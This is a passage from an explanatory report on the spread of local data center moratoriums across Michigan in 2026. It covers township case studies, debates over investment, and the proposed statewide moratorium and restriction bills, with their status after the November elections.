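That was good advice because six months from February 9 would end on August 9, the day before the board's August 10 meeting. Waiting could have left a short gap in which a developer could apply.

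On July 13 the board voted 5 to 0 to extend the moratorium by six months. Hoskins said it would last 12 months in total and that a longer one could invite a lawsuit, according to Solon Township's minutes. The minutes do not give an end date, but 12 months would end around February 9, 2027. The 569 residents who signed the petition had asked for an extension, and some speakers in June had wanted 12 more months.

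The board also unanimously hired Michael Homier of the law firm Foster Swift as special counsel, which met the requests for a specialized lawyer. Homier has experience with the risks of moratoriums because he reportedly drafted the one that a federal judge struck down in Ellington Township.

Solon's extension has a similar weakness because the board adopted it by resolution. The township may have been trying to fix this, since the planning commission's July 22 agenda (Solon Township, 2026) lists a six-month data center moratorium as an "ordinance amendment," alongside Draft 5. If the commission held a hearing and the board then adopted the amendment, the moratorium would be much easier to defend.

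Solon Township's board took no action on data centers at its August 10 meeting, according to the draft minutes. It is unclear whether the subcommittee finished a new draft in the fall. Draft 5 would take effect seven days after publication. If the final version keeps that delay, the board, which usually meets on the second Monday of the month, will probably have to adopt it by January 11, 2027, for the rules to take effect before the moratorium ends.

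## How the pauses spread across Michigan during 2026

At least six Michigan communities besides Northville, Saline and Oneida Township adopted data center moratoriums in January 2026. Most of the details below come from *Michigan Moratoria*, and Taylor's date comes from WKAR's tracker. Mason and Genoa Township were part of the same wave, though both probably voted in other months.

| Community | Adopted | Length | Reason or circumstances |
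|---|---|---|---|
| Saginaw | January 12 | 6 months | Concern about the water system |
| Pontiac | January 21 | 6 months | The mayor reported inquiries |
| Grand Blanc Township | January 21 | 1 year | High power and water use for few jobs |
| Village of Romeo | January 26 | 1 year | A 312-acre proposal in neighboring Washington Township |
| Sylvan Township | January | 6 months | Development around Chelsea and Saline |
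| Taylor | January | Not reported | Development across the region |
| Mason | December or January | 90 days | Time to create a new zoning district |
| Genoa Township | February 2 | 6 months | No applications |

The inventory dates Mason's moratorium to January, but also gives it a length of 90 days and an end date of March 15. Ninety days before March 15 is December 15, so the council may have acted in 2025.

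### From 19 communities to at least 52

In early February, Bridge Michigan counted at least 19 communities that had adopted or proposed moratoriums. Later that month, WKAR reported that at least 19 moratoriums were in effect. By late April, the news site MLive had found 51, according to Macomb Daily's *As data center moratoriums stack up* (2026). In late June, Michigan Public reported at least 52.

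Much of the increase before April came from new moratoriums. At least ten communities adopted them in February, including Solon Township, South Lyon and Sterling Heights. Washtenaw County had 14 by late April, most of them adopted after the approval of the Saline Township campus.

The small increase between April and June is less believable. MLive's figure was almost certainly too low, and more communities acted in May. Counts can easily miss places. *Michigan Moratoria* had 34 entries at the end of April, including proposals, a tribe and a water utility, but it omitted Oneida and Solon Townships.

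Nobody appears to have published a newer statewide count by early December. Lansing's moratorium took effect in July, and Kalamazoo adopted one in August. Alpena Township, in northeast Michigan, approved a one-year moratorium on November 23, according to The Alpena News' *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026). If the June figure was right, at least 55 communities have adopted a moratorium at some point. The number still in force could be lower, because many six-month moratoriums from the winter would have expired over the summer unless extended.

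The 51 communities with moratoriums in MLive's count covered 1,466 square miles, or 2.5 percent of Michigan's land. More than 1,300 local governments in the state have zoning power, so fewer than 4 percent of them had a moratorium.

### How communities influenced each other

South Lyon's council, which doubled its planned moratorium to match Northville's, was also reacting to a project in neighboring Lyon Township. City officials had heard the developer say it could take up to 53 million gallons of water a year (about 145,000 a day) but proposed to use about 9 million (about 25,000 a day), Rajkovic reported. Officials said the water would have to come from the local aquifer.

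In its measure, South Lyon asks owners who object to explain how the moratorium has hurt them. Council member Margaret Kurtzweil, a lawyer, called this "free discovery" because the city could compare an owner's statement with what the owner later claimed in court.

Lansing council member Ryan Kost defended the moratorium he had drafted by pointing out that several nearby communities had taken similar steps. Copying other communities saves time and makes a community look less hostile to business, but their choice of a particular length for a moratorium is weak evidence that the length is reasonable.

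Later moratoriums often covered more than data centers. Meridian Township, near Lansing, included battery storage in the six-month moratorium it adopted on May 19, according to WKAR's *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers*. Kalamazoo included battery storage and cryptocurrency mining in its moratorium.

Detroit's city council instead voted 6 to 2 on March 17 to ask Mayor Mary Sheffield to withhold data center permits for two years, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council asks mayor to consider data center moratorium* (2026). Allnutt's *Environmental groups call for Detroit data center moratorium as city develops ordinance* (2026) reported that environmental groups were still calling for a moratorium in September while the city worked on an ordinance.

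The Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians adopted the most open-ended pause. Its board voted unanimously on April 7 to prohibit AI data centers on tribal lands until a future board lifts the moratorium. The tribe must first study the environmental, cultural and energy effects and consult its community.

### Mason's repealed rules

Mason, a small city south of Lansing, finished its data center rules quickly, but they did not stay in force. During its moratorium, the council created a Technology Innovation district where data centers could be built. Mayor Russell Whipple saw a chance to increase the city's revenue and told Bridge Michigan, "I don't see them as the boogeyman."

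A petition by residents suspended the new ordinance, and the council then repealed it 4 to 2. The moratorium had already ended, because it was to last only until March 15 or the adoption of the new rules. At the end of April, the city had no replacement ordinance.

The petition gave opponents a clear victory by stopping a district that would have allowed data centers, but it also left Mason without the new standards or a moratorium. The repeal suggests that finishing rules early has little value if residents have not accepted them.

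### Lyon Township's late moratorium

Lyon Township's board adopted its moratorium on March 2 after nearly three hours of public comment, according to *Lyon Twp Board Enacts Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Center Projects* (Rajkovic, 2026). That story appeared the next morning, so the May date that Michigan Public later gave for the vote is wrong.

The moratorium was to last until September 8. One trustee said it was optimistic to expect the township to finish its work on land, water and energy rules in six months, and thought the board would be willing to extend the deadline. It is unclear whether the board did.

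Project Flex, the 1.8-million-square-foot campus, already had preliminary approval from the planning commission. The township attorney described the moratorium as both a halt and an instruction to the commission to review the ordinances. The halt came too late to help residents who mainly wanted to stop Project Flex, but the review could still affect the next project.

### Lowell Township writes rules without a pause

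On May 18, the day before Meridian Township adopted its moratorium, Lowell Township's board voted 5 to 2 against adopting one. Microsoft was considering a $1 billion hyperscale campus in a business park there. Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026) reported that many residents had spoken in favor of a pause, and that some booed and called for a recall after the vote.

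Trustee Andy Vander Ziel, who voted no, said the board needed expert advice and supported a committee to draft an ordinance. The need for advice justified a committee, but a moratorium would have given the committee time to work without the board having to decide on an application in the meantime.

Lowell Township's committee presented a draft ordinance of nearly 30 pages on November 16, according to *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments* (Meyer, 2026). Lowell had no moratorium but took about as long to produce a draft as Solon Township did under one. Lowell also accepted more risk, since Microsoft had already chosen a site.

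After the vote, three residents filed on November 10 to run against board members in 2027, citing the data center and a lack of transparency (Meyer, 2026, *3 Lowell neighbors file to challenge township board incumbents in 2027 election*). The year suggests a recall election, because Michigan townships normally elect their boards in presidential election years. Elsewhere in the state, residents had struggled to get recalls over data centers onto the ballot (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026, *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*).

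### The Ypsilanti utility's refusal

The Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority adopted a 12-month moratorium on water and sewer service on April 22. It applies to hyperscale and mid-size data centers, AI computing facilities and "high-performance computational centers", Michigan Public reported. The last term matters because the University of Michigan calls its project a "high-performance computing facility" rather than a data center.

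The authority wants to complete several studies before it commits to providing any service. Its wastewater master plan dates from 2018, before anyone proposed these projects.

Wendy Albers of Augusta Township supported the refusal because her township board had rezoned land for a data center despite strong opposition. "There's no one really protecting us," she said. The authority gave her a second chance to delay a project after the board had approved the rezoning. But it has to justify its refusal by the capacity of its pipes and treatment plant, and the studies could show that they have enough.

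### Van Buren Township approves Google's campus

Van Buren Township had decided that a moratorium was too legally risky, and on October 14 its planning commission voted 5 to 1 to approve the final site plan for Google's one-gigawatt campus, after nearly an hour of public comment. State regulators had approved wetland permits in August and the power contracts on October 1, so the vote was the last major approval the project needed, according to House (2026), in *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center*. Google expects the site to begin drawing power by late 2027.

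Several commissioners praised Google for agreeing to limit noise. Medina Atchinson said that if the township was going to have a data center, she would want it to be Google's. Neighbors were already complaining about construction noise and dust.

Because its zoning allowed data centers by right, the township did not have the stronger option of refusing a rezoning. It still gained some influence over the design by cooperating.

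Delhi Township, south of Lansing, acted much earlier in the process. *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* (House, 2026) reports that in late October, days after developers announced they were exploring a data center there, local officials urged them to "cease all efforts." Economic development officials had disclosed the project, near Holt, early in the hope of avoiding a dispute over secrecy. The early disclosure gave opponents more time to organize and did not win the township's support.

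### Would a pause drive away investment?

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argues that companies are choosing sites now and will not wait. Its director of state policy, Brad Tietz, told MLive that the longer a community keeps its moratorium, the less likely it is to attract investment. Steve DelBianco, who heads the technology industry group NetChoice, told Bridge Michigan, "We look for communities that want us."

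A community can lose a lot of revenue this way, though in Saline Township most of the property tax will go to schools and the county.

The evidence that moratoriums themselves drive companies away is mixed. The developer in Howell Township said it withdrew to "honor the current moratorium" and give the township time to write rules. This partly supports the industry's argument, but the developer also had reason to give a polite explanation, because both planning commissions had recommended against its project.

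Marjorie Steele, an activist who supports moratoriums, also saw signs of a "chilling effect" and cited a $120 million data center proposed for downtown Lansing. But its developer, Deep Green, withdrew in April, before the city had a moratorium. Public opposition and the difficulty of getting approval more likely explain the withdrawal.

In February, before most of the moratoriums, DTE's chief executive said that local moratoriums had "no impact" on the utility's list of possible projects. This does not contradict Tietz, because a developer can leave one township and stay in DTE's territory, so a community can lose an investment that Michigan keeps. Sarah Mills, the University of Michigan planning expert, thought the electricity supply might limit the number of large data centers in any case.

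Lansing's council heard several of these objections before it voted 7 to 1 for a 182-day moratorium, which ends on January 25, 2027. Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* quoted Jason Brown of the union UA Local 333, who thought the pause made the city look unwilling to consider new ideas for growth. Resident Brad Clark accepted that Lansing needed rules, but warned that using the pause to exclude data centers would cost residents investment and tax revenue.

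Council member Trini Pehlivanoglu answered that the city needed a specific definition of data centers and could not promise to keep them out forever. Nicole Keway Biber of the environmental group Clean Water Action was less concerned about losing developers. She said it would be "good" if requirements such as protecting drinking water and paying for removal made a company lose interest.

Jeremy Garza, who cast the only vote against, asked why the city was singling out data centers when other businesses also make noise and use water. The Mackinac Center, a free-market research group, made a similar argument in August in *Michigan legislators consider a variety of proposals, many bad, on data centers* (2026), which calls for the state to apply the same land, water and energy rules to every company. It also argues that a typical data center uses less water than a golf course and that new customers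 can spread the cost of the electric grid.

Garza's point is a good argument for general limits on noise and water. It is less persuasive against a temporary pause, because a city whose zoning does not define data centers still has to decide where they can go. The golf course comparison may be true of a typical data center, but the largest ones with evaporative cooling use millions of gallons a day.

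### A landowner's objection in Kalamazoo

In Kalamazoo, the objection came from Harbor Farmz, a cannabis company that was marketing its building as a possible data center. Its facility director, Nick Briggs, said a sale would let the company move elsewhere in the city and keep its employees. The city had received no application for the property.

The Kalamazoo City Commission unanimously adopted a one-year data center moratorium on August 17, according to Watershed Voice's *Kalamazoo City Commission passes one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Vice Mayor Drew Duncan said Harbor Farmz had not made a profit in six years and that the public should not have to rescue it. Commissioner Jeanne Hess was "torn" but voted yes, "with apologies" to the roughly 30 employees who could be affected.

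Duncan's answer misses part of the company's argument, since the company's profits don't affect whether the building would suit a data center. Commissioner Chris Praedel gave a better reason for caution when he noted that the property lies between the city's two most populous neighborhoods. Harbor Farmz can still sell to another kind of buyer, but a year's delay could be costly for a company already losing money. Kalamazoo also acted by resolution, so its moratorium has the same legal weakness as Saline's.

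### The proposed statewide moratorium

Local moratoriums leave developers free to apply in the next township. In February, Republican Representative Jennifer Wortz introduced House Bills 5594 through 5596, which would impose a statewide moratorium. Senator Jim Runestad, also a Republican, introduced Senate Bills 1018 through 1020 in June. Under either set of bills, the moratorium would last until April 1, 2027.

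Sen. Jim Runestad's *Runestad introduces legislation to create a 365-day moratorium* describes the pause as a year long. But the bills were introduced on June 4, 301 days before their end date, so the pause would have lasted only about ten months even if they had passed immediately.

According to Watershed Voice's *Michigan senator introduces statewide data center moratorium package* (2026), the Senate bills would stop local governments and the state environment department from issuing data center permits. The bills would also bar the MPSC from approving data centers' power contracts and new data centers from starting operations. Runestad's staff said projects already under construction would also have to wait.

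That would have been a serious problem for the Saline Township campus if its first building was ready before April. But the maximum fine is $1,000 a day, or about $300,000 for the whole period, which is trivial for a project worth tens of billions of dollars. The ban on permits and power contracts would have been much harder for a company to ignore.

The proposal has support in both parties. Democratic Representative Dylan Wegela spoke for it at a rally in Lansing in June, and Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for US Senate, endorsed a pause in August (Cama, 2026, *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium*). Governor Gretchen Whitmer and the Republican House speaker, Matt Hall, opposed it. Whitmer's spokesperson said the governor would veto any bill that prevented economic growth.

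Democratic Representative Joey Andrews argued that a moratorium would only postpone the hard decisions, though he supported more regulation. He said the state's data center law already addressed many concerns and was bringing renewable energy and power storage, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan lawmakers continue call for data center moratorium* (2026). However, the conditions in the tax exemption law apply only to companies that want the exemption.

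### The June package and other bills

Senate Democrats introduced most of an eight-bill package on June 18. It would restrict data centers without pausing them. Bridge Michigan reported these main provisions:

- A hyperscale data center could use at most 2 million gallons of water a day, and users of more than 550,000 gallons would need a new permit.
- Data centers above 20 megawatts would need 20-year power contracts and 90 percent renewable energy.
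- Public officials could not sign nondisclosure agreements about data centers, with some exceptions.
- No data center could get a permit without a legally binding agreement on benefits for the community.

Under the water rules, Thor Equities' data center near Ypsilanti would need the new permit because it would use a million gallons a day. The University of Michigan's project, also near Ypsilanti, would use up to 500,000 gallons a day, just below the threshold.

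The community agreement could give townships much more bargaining power, since a local government would be one of the parties. If a township could refuse to sign for any reason, the requirement might work as a veto. The package has no rules on noise, which the Citizens Research Council considers the most concerning problem, so local ordinances like Solon Township's draft would still have to address it.

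House Democrats followed with bills on community agreements, water use and removal of closed data centers. Whitmer supported the Senate package and in July announced her own plan, which combined new laws with a pledge for companies to sign, according to *Whitmer data center proposal echoes legislative Dem plans* (Jackson, 2026).

Two less prominent House bills would address problems that local officials and residents have already faced. House Bill 5882 would create a formal process for local governments to pause large data center projects, with public input and impact studies. It could settle some of the legal uncertainty about moratoriums. Critics of the Saline Township contracts wanted a contested case, and House Bill 5982 would require one before the MPSC approved preferential rates for a large data center.

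Republican Jim DeSana and Democrats Dylan Wegela and Erin Byrnes also sponsored a repeal of the tax exemption in the House. Repeal would remove an incentive to build data centers in Michigan, but it would also remove the exemption's conditions on clean energy and municipal water.

### After the November elections

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

| Proposal | Last known progress |
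|---|---|
| Statewide moratorium | Senate bills sent to the Government Operations committee in June |
| Senate Democrats' restrictions | Sent to the Energy and Environment committee |
| House Democrats' restrictions | Introduced in late June |
| Formal process for local moratoriums | Still a proposal in August |
| Repeal of the tax exemption | No progress by late April |

Michigan's two-year legislative session ends in December, and bills that have not passed will expire. Some lawmakers expected little activity in the final weeks, according to *Gretchen Whitmer urges more action on housing. But will lame-duck be lame?* (Hermani, 2026). Supporters will probably have to reintroduce their bills in January.

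The Democrats' restrictions will then have a much better chance of passing. The Republican-led House had been the main obstacle to the Senate package. *Democrats take full control of Legislature, Michigan government. What to expect* (Hermani, 2026) reported that Democrats won the state House in November, enlarged their Senate majority and kept the governor's office.

Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson has promised enforceable standards, local involvement and low energy costs, according to her campaign's *Benson takes on data center boom with stricter safeguards* (2026). Her husband, Ryan Friedrichs, is a vice president of Related Digital, the Saline Township developer, and has said he will stay out of any state work.

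A statewide moratorium still looks unlikely. Its main sponsors are Republicans, who will be in the minority in both chambers, and Benson has campaigned for regulation rather than a pause. A new bill would also need an end date later than April 1, which is only three months after the new government takes office. Repeal of the tax exemption has Democratic sponsors and may be more likely to pass, but the Senate Democrats left it out of their June package.
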